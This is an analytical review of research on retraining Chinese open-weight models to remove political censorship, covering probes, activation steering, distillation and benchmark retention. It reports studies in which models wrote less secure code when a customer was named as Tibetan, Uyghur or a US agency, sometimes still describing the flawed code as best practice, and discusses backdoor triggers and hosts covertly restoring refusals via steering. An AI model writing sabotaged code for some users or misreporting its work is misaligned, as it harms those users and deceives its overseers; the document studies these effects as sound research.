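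The hobbyist tested only one dataset and one group of settings, and acknowledges that more data or a larger adapter might have worked. Interpretic's edit suggests that the refusals aren't permanent, since the edited model gave substantive answers to nearly all of the sensitive questions in Chinese. But the hobbyist's test does show that a few hundred preference examples aren't always enough to remove the refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they are a thin layer everywhere.

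Retraining for other purposes can also leave the political behaviour in place. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) reports Hirundo's tests of "decision models", small models used, for example, to decide whether another AI system should answer a request. Several Western companies have built theirs on Qwen. Hirundo compared requests about China with matching requests about somewhere else, scoring each from 0 to 100 on how much it deserved restriction. The requests about China scored 16 points higher on Perplexity's model, 15.8 points higher on Cloudflare's, and 23.1 points higher on one from another project. A decision model from OpenAI showed practically no difference (−0.2).

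Even Perplexity, which had retrained R1 to remove Chinese censorship, published a Qwen-based model with some of the same behaviour. Leybovich attributes the bias to Qwen rather than to the vendors' own data. He is likely right, because the bias appears in several companies' models, though he works for a company that sells the remedy. When Hirundo added an adapter to 17 models, the gap shrank by between 46% and 82%, but four of them still had a larger gap than the 5.1 points of Google's decision model.

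### What outsiders have found

The most useful outside evidence comes from Vals AI, which made none of the retrained models. In its October 2026 survey, Ozerov found that some fine-tuned versions of Qwen leaned less pro-China and endorsed official positions less often, but that "the original model's lean can still creep out". This supports the claim that retraining reduces the behaviour, but casts doubt on whether it removes it completely. The survey appeared before Interpretic's model and Arete, so it can't confirm or contradict their results.

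A political lean could easily survive in languages the developers didn't use for training or testing. Interpretic tested political questions only in Chinese. Park points out that all of Arete's training and test prompts are in English, and that Nous has published no results in Chinese or Korean. The lack of Chinese results is a serious gap, because models tend to answer more favourably to China in Chinese, and Interpretic found that Qwen3.8-27B censored most of its Chinese answers. Arete's training may carry over to Chinese, but the English score is weak evidence that it does.

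A test can also miss a slant that doesn't involve any official phrase. China Media Project's *tokens of ai bias* (2026) describes how China's international communication centres draw attention away from human rights abuses with a steady supply of positive messages about traditional culture, green technology and foreign investment, and argues that the Qwen3 models present a similar alternative narrative. For example, a model asked about pollution in a Chinese city might talk mainly about solar panels. If the answer left out the required facts, Nous's fact score would fall, but the propaganda score might stay at 0 because each sentence was true and the judge had no suitable phrase to quote.

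Few direct replications exist. Microsoft's test of Perplexity's R1 1776 comes closest, but Microsoft is a competitor and measured only how often the model responded and how relevant its answers were. As of 1 November 2026, anoni.net had found no third-party replication of the Interpretic or Hirundo results and no reply from the Qwen team. Arete should be easier to check because Nous has published the weights, prompts and grading scripts. Another group could rerun the test with a different judge or translate it into Chinese, but nobody appears to have published such a test yet.

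### Removing a bias or installing another

The developers describe their aims differently. Perplexity calls its model unbiased. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026), a Hirundo study mainly about code security, describes Hirundo's treatment both as removing the model's "CCP alignment" and as "Westernization", as if the two were the same. Nous Research is more open about wanting to instil values. It says it trained Arete "to reinforce Western values" and hopes other developers will also make models that reflect their own worldviews.

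Nous justifies this partly as a defence against uniformity. It argues that the leading AI companies share very similar worldviews, so AI agents that depend on their models might all make the same mistakes, and that open weights give people an alternative. But Arete learned its new answers from another American company's model, and its propaganda score is now about the same as those of the Western models Nous tested. On this measure, at least, the retraining made the available models more alike. (Whether a student also picks up its teacher's other views is a separate question.)

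There is still a good case that much of the change only removes bias. If police froze a newspaper's accounts, saying so doesn't make an answer Western, and many of the facts Nous requires come from the Chinese government's own laws. A user who asks about a law and gets a refusal is worse off, whatever their politics. Hirundo's decision models also provide some evidence. Its treatment narrowed the gap between China and other places without reversing it, as we would expect from removing a bias. But that test covers only whether a model would restrict a request, not the content of its answers about China.

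Critics say the same retraining shows how to add bias. In a comment on R1 1776 titled *This model actually demonstrated how to bias a model*, yuanpinz argues that Perplexity only moved the output towards the view the company preferred, and that an unbiased model would present every perspective and describe the likely biases of each.

Nous's scoring rules conflict with that standard. They count an answer as propaganda if it states all the facts but presents the official account as equally valid. This seems right when the dispute is about whether something happened, because treating a documented event and its denial as equals would mislead the reader. It is much less clearly right when the dispute is about whether a policy was justified, since an even-handed answer might have to take the government's reasons seriously. Praising the Chinese government's conduct also raises the propaganda score,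 but condemning it doesn't.

Whether "removal" is a fair description therefore depends on the type of question. It is fair for the 564 prompts that ask for documented facts, where it means giving the facts instead of a refusal or a false official account. For the 222 prompts that test whether a model accepts an official interpretation, Nous set its own standard for which interpretations are acceptable, so training a model to meet that standard partly replaces one set of interpretations with another.

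It is unknown how far Arete has adopted Western values more broadly. Park notes that Nous measured only whether the model states documented facts and whether it adopts the Chinese government's account. The prompts all concern subjects that Beijing censors or explains with an official narrative. A model that stated every required fact, always condemned China and excused the same conduct by the United States would get a perfect score. Asking Arete matched questions about several governments would show whether it now judges them all by the same standard. Researchers have already used this method with requests for help organising protests.

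## Is the earlier political training erased or only overridden?

When a retrained model describes the Tiananmen crackdown accurately, the training that once made it refuse may be gone, or it may still be in the weights but outweighed by newer training. A test such as the one Nous gave Arete-27B would produce the same score either way. The difference shows up when someone trains the model again, or when a user asks in a language or for a task that the retraining didn't cover. The experiments with party preferences suggest overriding, since preferences that training had already reversed were easier to reverse again than preferences that had never changed. Other evidence comes from researchers who examined or altered the activations inside Chinese models.

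### Recognising a topic and deciding what to do about it

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) divides a censored answer into three steps. The model first detects that the prompt concerns a sensitive subject. A policy learned in post-training then determines the kind of reply, such as a factual answer, a refusal or the official account, and the model writes it. If this is right, post-training mostly changes the middle step and leaves the model's knowledge in place. The steps describe the model's behaviour, and nobody has located three matching parts inside it.

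A common way to look for the first step is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the subject of a prompt from the model's activations. Frank used 24 prompts on subjects that are sensitive in China and 24 matched prompts on other subjects. The probe sorted all 48 correctly in all nine open-weight models. This is weak evidence of a built-in detector for political danger, because the same kind of probe also separated questions about food from questions about technology without a mistake. It even reached 100% after Frank shuffled the labels at random, so that they no longer matched any real category.

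The probe succeeds because it has far more freedom than data. In Qwen3-8B, each prompt produces a list of 4,096 activations, x₁ to x₄₀₉₆. The probe looks for numbers w₁ to w₄₀₉₆ and b that make

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆x₄₀₉₆ + b

positive for one group of prompts and negative for the other. It has 4,097 numbers to adjust and only 48 prompts to satisfy. The same thing happens with three dots on a sheet of paper. Unless they all lie on one line, a single straight line can separate them however you colour them. With a fourth dot, some colourings become impossible. Forty-eight points in 4,096 dimensions are nowhere near that limit, so a perfect score was guaranteed.

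Testing the probe on prompts it hasn't seen is more informative. Accuracy with shuffled labels fell to about 50% on these prompts, no better than guessing. With the real labels, it was between 73% and 100%, depending on the model. When the probe was trained on five subjects and tested on a sixth, accuracy was between 93.8% and 100%. These are each model's best results from any layer, and some subjects had only two test prompts. Still, the models seem to represent political sensitivity in general, not just particular topics.

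However, recognising a sensitive subject is not evidence of political training. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini scored 99% on the test with a hidden subject, the same as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. A model has to register that Tiananmen is contentious to discuss it sensibly. Yi-1.5-9B, which Frank left out of his main results because of problems with the data, also recognised the sensitive prompts but never refused one in English and rarely did in Chinese. If a probe showed that Arete still recognises forbidden subjects, we therefore could not conclude from this whether Alibaba's policy had survived.

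### What happened when Frank suppressed the political direction

To test whether the recognition affects what a model does, Frank suppressed a "political direction" in four models. It is like the refusal direction, but comes from comparing sensitive prompts with ordinary ones. Frank reports that three of the models then gave accurate answers: GLM-4-9B, Phi-4-mini and DeepSeek's small retrained version of an Alibaba model.

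The detailed results are less impressive than that summary. Human coders judged 17 of 32 answers from these three models accurate with the direction suppressed, up from 15 before. Evasive answers fell from six to four. The models had originally refused only 4% to 10% of English prompts, and Phi-4-mini is an American model that presumably had no Chinese censorship to remove. The experiment shows that suppressing the direction didn't damage these models' knowledge, because none of their answers named the wrong event, but it is much weaker evidence that the direction had been preventing accurate answers.

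Qwen3-8B refused more often, at 23.6%. Suppressing its political direction stopped the refusals, but 39% of its answers then described the wrong event, in some cases Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. Another 20% gave the wrong date, and only 1% were accurate. (Frank's headline figure of 72% for invented answers seems to include vague ones that no longer addressed the subject at all.) The paper concludes that the political direction in this model also encodes facts, such as where and when the event happened, so suppressing the direction suppresses those facts too.

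The intervention is crude and may also have caused some of the inventions itself. The Qwen answers came from runs at several strengths, the strongest of which makes the model less coherent, and about 19% of the answers were garbled. Frank also tried suppressing the direction associated with refusing harmful requests, but this did not recover the facts either. Qwen3-8B then named no wrong events, but it still refused 35% of the time and gave no fully accurate answers.

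A single direction also probably doesn't control refusals on all political subjects. The direction that removed nearly all refusals about Tiananmen came from prompts about Tiananmen alone, while a direction based on eight subjects lowered Qwen3-8B's refusals only from 23.6% to about 18%. This fits the hobbyist's experience with Qwen3.8-27B, where retraining improved some other answers but left refusals about Tiananmen intact.

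The most convincing evidence that the facts survive comes from testing a model without modifying it. GLM-Z1-9B gave detailed, accurate answers to all 32 sensitive prompts in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen, but in Chinese it refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. The weights were the same, so the model had the information in both cases, and whether it used it depended on the language of the question. Retraining a model in English could plausibly change its behaviour in English and leave much of its behaviour in Chinese unchanged.

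CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a similar split within a single reply. The security company asked DeepSeek-R1 to write software for Falun Gong, and the model refused in 45% of cases. In its visible reasoning, the model sometimes called the group sensitive, then wrote a detailed plan with pieces of code, but its final answer was a one-line apology. CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly, so a filter on DeepSeek's servers could not have caused the refusals. R1 was evidently able to do the work, and something it learned in training made it refuse after planning it.

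### Fewer refusals, more official answers

If a learned policy chooses between kinds of reply, a developer can reduce refusals without making the model any more open. Frank thinks this happened in Alibaba's Qwen family. The study tested each model with 16 accusatory or provocative questions in Chinese. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated every non-refusal on a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (official talking points that deny established facts).

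| Model | Released | Refusals | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

Refusals fell from 25% to zero between the second generation and the third, while the answers became slightly more state-aligned. The same models scored about 1 on matched questions about Western history, such as the 1970 shooting of student protesters at Kent State University, so they weren't simply deferring to governments in general.

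The trend is uncertain. A fall from 25% to zero is a change of four answers, and the generation before had refused only once. Two of the answers from Qwen3.5-9B were short scripts that the judge also flagged as resembling refusals. Frank's own separate screen of commercial models shows how misleading small samples can be. With eight prompts, Moonshot's Kimi-K2 appeared to censor Chinese subjects more than matched Western ones by 88 percentage points. With 32 prompts, the gap was 9 points. The gap for Baidu's ERNIE went from −50 to +74 points.

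The judge, Gemini, also introduces some error. On another set of answers, it labelled 43 as evasive, and a human agreed on only 14.

The broader warning about relying on refusal rates is much better supported. Human coders read 32 Chinese answers from Qwen2.5-7B, classified 94% as propaganda and found no refusals. This also suggests that official answers were already the norm in 2024, rather than emerging only after refusals disappeared. Retraining that removes only the refusals could likewise produce a model that answers with propaganda.

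### Steering a model without retraining it

In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) altered the activations of Chinese models at run time without changing the weights, a method they call steering. They work for Multiverse Computing, a company that modifies and compresses models.

Their measure of refusal covers more than apologies. The model answers a prompt several times, and a judge model labels each answer as a refusal (+1) or not (−1). State-aligned answers and changes of subject can count as refusals too. The researchers then combine the labels into a score between −1 and +1:

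c = p⁺ − p⁻

Here p⁺ is the combined weight of the refusals and p⁻ is that of the other answers. An answer gets more weight if the model assigns it a higher probability. Suppose three answers have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the judge labels the first two as refusals. The score is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, so the model mostly refuses. A model that always gives a substantive answer scores −1.

Steering almost completely removed an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's refusals on politically sensitive subjects while preserving nearly all of its performance on general benchmarks. Steering also worked on a 4-billion-parameter model. García-Ferrero and colleagues argue that they added no knowledge and only removed a constraint on using it. This is true in the sense that any facts the steered model stated must already have been in its weights. But a judge that looks for refusals doesn't establish that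 the new answers are correct. A model can stop refusing and still answer incorrectly, as Frank's Qwen3-8B did when it started talking about Pearl Harbor.

The two studies' findings also differ on how compactly the policy is stored. García-Ferrero and colleagues found the refusal signal spread over many dimensions, which does not fit well with the idea that a single direction switches refusal on and off. This spread may help explain why Frank's direction for eight subjects had so little effect.

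Steering only overrides the original political training, which remains in the model file, and the old answers return as soon as the operator turns the steering off. The same method can also make a model refuse political questions that it would otherwise answer. A company that hosts Arete could therefore restore refusals without changing the weights, and anyone who tested the downloaded version would see no sign of it.

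### Traces of the new training, and of the old

Retraining changes the weights and can leave traces of its own. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning on a single narrow subject. They gave both versions ordinary, unrelated text and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference over the first few tokens was enough to identify the subject of the training. When the researchers amplified this difference and added it back to the model, the model wrote text resembling its training examples. This worked on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

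Arete seems a good candidate for the same effect, since Nous trained it only on politically sensitive subjects. If so, traces of its political retraining would be present even in conversations about cooking or tax. These traces might not change any answer, but they would mean the retraining hadn't simply restored the model Alibaba would have produced without political examples.

The method reveals more about the newer training than the older, because it requires a copy of the model from just before the training being studied, and no such copy is public for Alibaba's political examples. Minder and colleagues also found that mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removed the traces. Alibaba presumably trained on its political examples alongside much other material, so any trace should be faint. This fits the modest signal that Haselhorst and colleagues found in Qwen 2.5.

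A relearning test would come closer to answering the question. Researchers could take a model whose training stages are all public, such as Olmo 3, teach it to refuse questions about Tiananmen and then retrain it to answer them. They would then train this model and an untouched copy of the original on the same few dozen refusals. If the retrained model resumes refusing much sooner than the copy starts to, its old policy was still there. If both learn at the same speed, the retraining probably erased it. Liu and colleagues' experiments with 40 opposing examples resemble this test, but they used survey answers, not political censorship.

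The evidence favours the view that the earlier political training is overridden, at least for the methods studied so far. It is strongest for models retaining facts that their policy keeps out of their answers. Nobody has shown this for a model like Arete, where full fine-tuning on tens of thousands of examples could have removed far more than a steering vector does.

### Insecure code for some customers

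Any political training that survives might matter outside political conversations too. CrowdStrike gave 50 programming tasks to R1 and added a short, irrelevant phrase about the customer to the model's instructions, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". A judge model rated the security of the code. It identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of the 85 replies that a person also checked.

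Without any such phrase, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. Lawfare reports a rate of 16% for a Western open model in the same study, so R1's rate is not unusually bad. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. In one example, R1 wrote sound code for handling PayPal payments until the customer became a Tibetan financial institution. It then put secret values directly in the code, read user data insecurely, and wrote code that wasn't valid in the programming language. It still described the code as following PayPal's best practices.

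The Tibet figure deserves some caution because it appears to be the largest increase among the 121 combinations of phrases CrowdStrike tested, with 250 replies each. If both percentages come from 250 replies, a gap that large would arise by chance in about 3% of comparisons, or three or four times in 120. CrowdStrike also says that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong made code significantly less secure. Those pooled results would be much better evidence than the Tibet figure alone, but the company doesn't give the rates.

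In its second experiment, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community, with accounts and an administration panel. The site worked, but it never checked whether a visitor had logged in, so anyone could open the panel and see the users' data. When CrowdStrike repeated the request, every site had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. The flaws in websites for a football fan club were far less serious.

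CrowdStrike also tested a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, and found much the same biases, often in a more extreme form. That model started from American weights, so the bias most likely came from R1's outputs. This suggests that training on a Chinese model's answers can pass on its political reactions even when a company doesn't use Chinese weights.

Booz Allen, an American consultancy that does much of its work for the US government, tested four newer Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in *What's in America's Code?* (2026). It compared the code each model wrote for an unnamed customer with the code it wrote for a US federal agency. When the customer was the agency, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%, two other Chinese models' scores rose by 20% and 5%, Kimi K2.5's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%. Booz Allen concludes that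 three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code for the government, but the 5% increase is weak evidence for the third.

According to the technical appendix, Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities because of refusals. This is a serious problem for the comparison because, if a model refuses some customers or tasks more often than others, the remaining replies are no longer comparable, and a difference in their average security may come from which requests the model answered. The appendix also says that every Chinese model refused all the tasks directed against China while accepting the matching ones about Russia, but none of the average refusal rates in its own chart is above 80%.

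### Hirundo's test of Qwen3-Coder

Luria's study for Hirundo is narrower and better controlled. Hirundo ran a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder on its own machines and had it repeatedly build the same small web service, in which users sign up, log in and store a private piece of text. Only the phrase naming the customer changed. Hirundo then started each app and attacked it with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark for the security of generated code. An app counted as exploitable if at least one attack succeeded, which is a stricter standard than a judge's opinion of the code.

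| Customers compared | Problem | First customer | Second customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese defence contractors | Exploitable | 70% | 59% |
| Hong Kong democracy group and a neutral customer | Any user can read others' private text | Nearly half | About a third |
| US defence contractor and a neutral customer, with an instruction to write secure code | Exploitable | 74% | 59% |

Luria describes the first gap as a 19% higher risk, which is the ratio of 70 to 59. The absolute difference is 11 points. With 190 apps for each contractor, a gap this large would occur by chance 2% to 3% of the time. The third gap, which is based on fewer apps, would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Neither gap is negligible, but each headline gap involves a different pairing. Four kinds of customer and two kinds of flaw allow many pairings, so it matters how Hirundo chose these three.

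The choice of task also limits the result. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* explains that Hirundo picked this task from 11 because it had shown the clearest gap in a small trial. The larger experiment can still be sound for that task, but the average gap across ordinary programming work is probably smaller. Hirundo also tested only one original model and deliberately chose extreme customers. The neutral customers in the Hong Kong comparison included a football fan club but not a democracy group from somewhere else, which would have been an obvious control. Without that control, the experiment can't rule out that the model writes worse code for any political campaign.

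In *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, Uren (2026) objects, more practically, that anyone planning to use this code would need other safeguards whoever the customer was, because even the Chinese contractor received an exploitable app 59% of the time.

### Does removing the political training repair the code?

Hirundo then applied its behavioural unlearning, the same kind of treatment it had used on Qwen3.6, and repeated the test. None of the three gaps remained statistically significant. On ten other programming tasks, the modified model built working apps about as often as the original, and a similar number of those apps were exploitable. Luria takes this as proof that the weakness is in the weights and comes from the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party.

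The first half of that claim is sound. Hirundo ran the model itself and changed only the customer, so the difference must come from the weights. The second half depends on a treatment that Hirundo designed, applied and sells. Unlearning may have changed how the model responds to any named customer, including ones with no political meaning. A useful control would have been a copy given the same amount of training on an unrelated subject. If the gaps had closed in that copy too, political alignment would not be the explanation.

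A gap that is no longer significant may still exist. With 190 apps in each group, the test would usually miss a real gap of five points. One gap also remained significant. Hirundo reports in the appendix that the modified model still wrote less secure code for the US contractor than for a neutral customer, and interprets this as the model now reacting to the type of organisation instead of the country. That could be right, because Uren notes that the modified model's code was equally insecure for the American and Chinese contractors. If Hirundo is right, some of the original difference between the US contractor and neutral customers had nothing to do with politics.

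None of the three studies has evidence that anyone intended these flaws. Luria calls the earlier results early evidence of backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. Booz Allen says it has no proof that the models introduce flaws intentionally, and Hirundo's appendix says its study can't determine whether the flaws were intended.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code, and instead suggests emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow subject causes bad behaviour in others. If R1 had learned to associate Uyghurs or Falun Gong with something bad, their names might lead it to produce worse work of any kind. This explanation seems more likely because Qwen 2.5 also favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, which no developer could have put on a list. Researchers could test it by changing the customer's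 name step by step, from a real Uyghur group to an invented one and then to a minority in another country. The effect would probably stop quite suddenly if it came from a planted trigger, but should fade gradually if it came from a learned association.

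## Which capabilities survive retraining?

After Hirundo's treatment, Qwen3-Coder built working apps about as often as before. Companies that retrained models to answer political questions also report little change in mathematics and coding. Test scores measure knowledge less reliably than they measure these skills, because a model that refuses a factual question loses the same points as one that never learned the answer.

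### Scores before and after

Perplexity compared R1 1776 with the original DeepSeek-R1 on four public tests. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the scores differed by a few tenths of a percent on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), DROP (reading comprehension) and MATH-500 (mathematics problems). The gap was larger on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. Razzaq reports results for Arete-27B on Hermes Bench and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests AI agents on command-line tasks.

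| Retrained model | Test | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 1776 | AIME 2024 | 80.96% | 79.8% |
| Arete-27B | Hermes Bench | 65.77% | 65.60% |
| Arete-27B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67% | 70% |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so R1 1776's drop in score is about a third of one problem. DeepSeek had reported 79.8% for the original R1, so two measurements of the original differed by as much as the original and retrained models did. Perplexity concludes that its retraining had no effect on R1's core reasoning. That seems right for mathematics, though four tests can't cover everything people use R1 for.

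Nous calls the small fall on Hermes Bench noise and takes no credit for the gain on Terminal-Bench. This is sensible, since there is no obvious reason why training on answers about Chinese politics would improve a model's use of the command line. An earlier version of Terminal-Bench had 89 tasks. On a test of that size, three points is two or three tasks, so a real loss of two or three points would also be hard to detect.

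Liu and colleagues provide more detail, because they ran their models trained on Democratic and Republican survey answers through eight general benchmarks. They found no systematic link between the mixture of opinions in the training data and performance. The training itself did change some scores, as these averages over the eleven mixtures show:

| Model (base → after SFT) | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
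|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.8 → 61.7 | 49.7 → 39.8 | 9.1 → 12.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.4 → 77.1 | 83.0 → 83.4 | 36.2 → 27.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 64.5 → 61.8 | 68.8 → 65.5 | 11.3 → 14.3 |

GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and IFEval checks whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit. Llama lost almost 10 points on GSM8K, while the standard deviation across the eleven mixtures was only 2.1. Adding DPO or GRPO after SFT did no further damage, and Llama scored 42.4% with DPO and 40.8% with GRPO. Every training path began with SFT, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

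The format of the training examples probably explains part of the loss. The models had learned to reply with a single option number, which is poor preparation for problems that take several steps. When the examples included written reasoning, Llama scored 48.1% on GSM8K after SFT, close to its starting score, and OLMo rose to 72.4%, but Qwen fell to 76.6%.

After SFT, GRPO and DPO on examples with written reasoning, Llama scored 52.5% on MMLU, more than 14 points below the base model. Liu and colleagues score MMLU from the probabilities a model gives to the answer options before it writes anything, so a model trained to reason first may do badly even if it has kept the knowledge being tested.

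### Why a skill can survive

Arete's training set was tiny compared with Qwen's original training text, and each training step was also small. Razzaq gives a peak learning rate of 0.00001 and 1,202 steps. Nous used the AdamW optimisation method, which moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at most in each step. A weight that moved in the same direction every time could therefore change by about 0.012. If the directions were random, the movements would mostly cancel, and the weight would typically change by about 0.00035 (0.00001 × √1,202). Weights in models of this kind are often a few hundredths in size, so most probably changed only slightly.

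Small changes don't guarantee that a model's other capabilities survive. These were large enough to change what the model writes about Hong Kong, so they could in principle have damaged its code as well. The content of the training examples also matters. Perplexity's answers imitated R1's usual way of reasoning, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, so the model was still being trained to reason that way while it learned new political answers. Liu and colleagues' models were instead trained to reply with a single number.

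Developers can also penalise a model for moving away from its starting point, for example with the KL term in GRPO. Such a penalty can't explain Arete's scores, because Nous used only SFT, which doesn't include one in its standard form. Perplexity seems to have used only SFT too.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, many researchers would have given a simpler explanation, that post-training barely changes a model's abilities. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposed this as the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and skills in pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people.

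"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" proposes that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. The evidence was a 65-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference optimisation. Human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's, or better, in 43% of comparisons. This was impressive for so little training, but people comparing two answers may respond to tone and layout as much as to correctness. The test was therefore best suited to measuring style and format, which the hypothesis already accepts that post-training can change.

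*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on growing numbers of examples. A handful was enough to teach response style, but scores on tests with right and wrong answers, covering mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, kept rising with more examples. The models could also learn new facts during post-training and use them to answer questions.

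The effects of reinforcement learning are even harder to reconcile with the hypothesis that post-training mainly changes a model's style. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning alone raised a base model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam from 15.6% to 71.0%.

One reply comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which gave base models many attempts at each problem. With enough attempts, the base models solved at least as many problems as the versions trained with reinforcement learning. The training had apparently made successful reasoning much more likely without extending the range of problems the models could solve. This supports part of the hypothesis, but only if a skill that works once in a hundred attempts counts as one the model already has. For someone who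 needs a correct answer the first time, post-training clearly adds capability.

Arete's scores could be stable even if the hypothesis were false. Post-training can build skills when the data exercise them, and a short training run on political questions can still leave those skills intact.

### What makes a model forget

Researchers call the loss of old abilities during new training catastrophic forgetting. The studies of reinforcement learning and SFT described earlier found that reinforcement learning usually causes less of it. An example shows why. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly in a brief style 40% of the time, correctly in a detailed style 10% of the time, and wrongly the other 50%. GRPO rewards both correct styles, so it might end at 80% brief and 20% detailed. SFT on examples that are all detailed would push that style towards 100%. Both models now always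 answer correctly, but their KL divergences from the original are quite different:

GRPO: 0.8 × log(0.8 / 0.4) + 0.2 × log(0.2 / 0.1) ≈ 0.69

SFT: 1 × log(1 / 0.1) ≈ 2.30

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al.) found that how far training moved a model from its starting point, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning on examples built to keep this distance small forgot even less than models trained with reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore seems to depend on how far training moves the model rather than on the training method.

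Arete doesn't fit this account well. It learned from another model's answers, many of which Qwen would rarely have written, so we would expect some forgetting. The training may have been too short to cause much, or the losses may be in areas that agent benchmarks don't cover. *Arete-27B* notes that all the training prompts were in English, so the model's Chinese writing would be a good place to look for them.

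LoRA also limits forgetting, by restricting the changes that training can make. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 2 models on code and mathematics and found that LoRA generally learned the new subject less well than full fine-tuning but kept more of the model's other abilities. It has since become less clear that LoRA learns less. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), Schulman and Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets if the settings were right, and fell behind when there was more data than the adapter had capacity for.

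The training method alone doesn't determine which capabilities survive, though. Liu and colleagues used LoRA in their main experiments, and their Llama model still lost 10 points on GSM8K, while Nous used full fine-tuning and found no clear loss. This isn't a fair comparison of methods, because Liu and colleagues started from smaller base models and trained them on much shorter answers. Model size may also help, since the 2026 study of fine-tuning on school mathematics found that larger models kept more of their earlier training, and R1 1776 has 671 billion parameters.

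### Withheld facts and missing facts

A political question can test whether a model has a skill, has learned a fact, or withholds a fact it has learned. Summarising a court judgment pasted into the prompt takes skill but no prior knowledge of the case. Explaining why a newspaper closed takes a fact, and a model that leaves it out may be withholding it or may never have learned it. A fairly small amount of retraining can fix withholding, but a model that never learned the fact needs a source for it, such as new training text or a search engine.

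Nous Research's fact score, which runs from 0 to 5, mixes all of these. Qwen3.8-27B scored 2.32, Arete 2.98 and the teacher, Inkling, 3.96. These scores are not enough to conclude that the 0.66-point gap between Qwen and Arete represents facts Qwen was withholding, or that the 0.98-point gap between Arete and Inkling represents facts Qwen never learned.

Part of the improvement may come from new knowledge. Nous removed training prompts that overlapped with the test, but the remaining prompts covered the same broad subjects, and Inkling's answers to them could easily contain facts needed to answer test questions. If a training answer explained a provision of the Hong Kong security law, Arete could have learned it from that answer rather than recovering knowledge that Alibaba's training had suppressed.

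The remaining gap could likewise include facts that Arete still withholds, or facts that it could have given but left out because a reasonable answer might include different facts from the ones on Nous's list. The average doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Still, missing knowledge probably explains much of the gap, as Gemma 4 31B's low score already suggested. Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B, another American model of about Arete's size that rarely gives state-aligned answers, scored only 3.02, while Mistral Large 4, a much larger French model, scored 3.65. This is roughly what we would expect if larger models retain more information about Chinese laws and news reports. Letting Arete reason before it answered also raised its score only slightly, from 2.88 to a provisional 3.07 at the same temperature.

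Trying to close such a gap by imitation could lead a model to invent facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found that a model learned examples containing unfamiliar facts more slowly than ones that matched its existing knowledge. As it learned the unfamiliar examples, it began to invent more facts elsewhere. A student trained on a better-informed teacher might therefore pick up the teacher's confident manner faster than its knowledge. Counting the facts Arete missed separately from those it contradicted would show whether this happened.

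A better test of withholding would put the source document in the prompt and ask the question again. A model that had never learned the facts could now read them, while a model still following its old political training might refuse or give the official account anyway. Testing Qwen and Arete with and without the document would give a much better estimate of how much knowledge the retraining released. The estimate would still be imperfect because the document might also prompt a model to discuss something it would otherwise avoid.

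### Leaving material out of training

Retraining changes what a finished model does. A developer can also try to prevent a capability from forming by removing the relevant material from the training data. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, its open-weight model of October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of Moonshot's own test, in which a model has to exploit real software flaws:

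| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (the predecessor) | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

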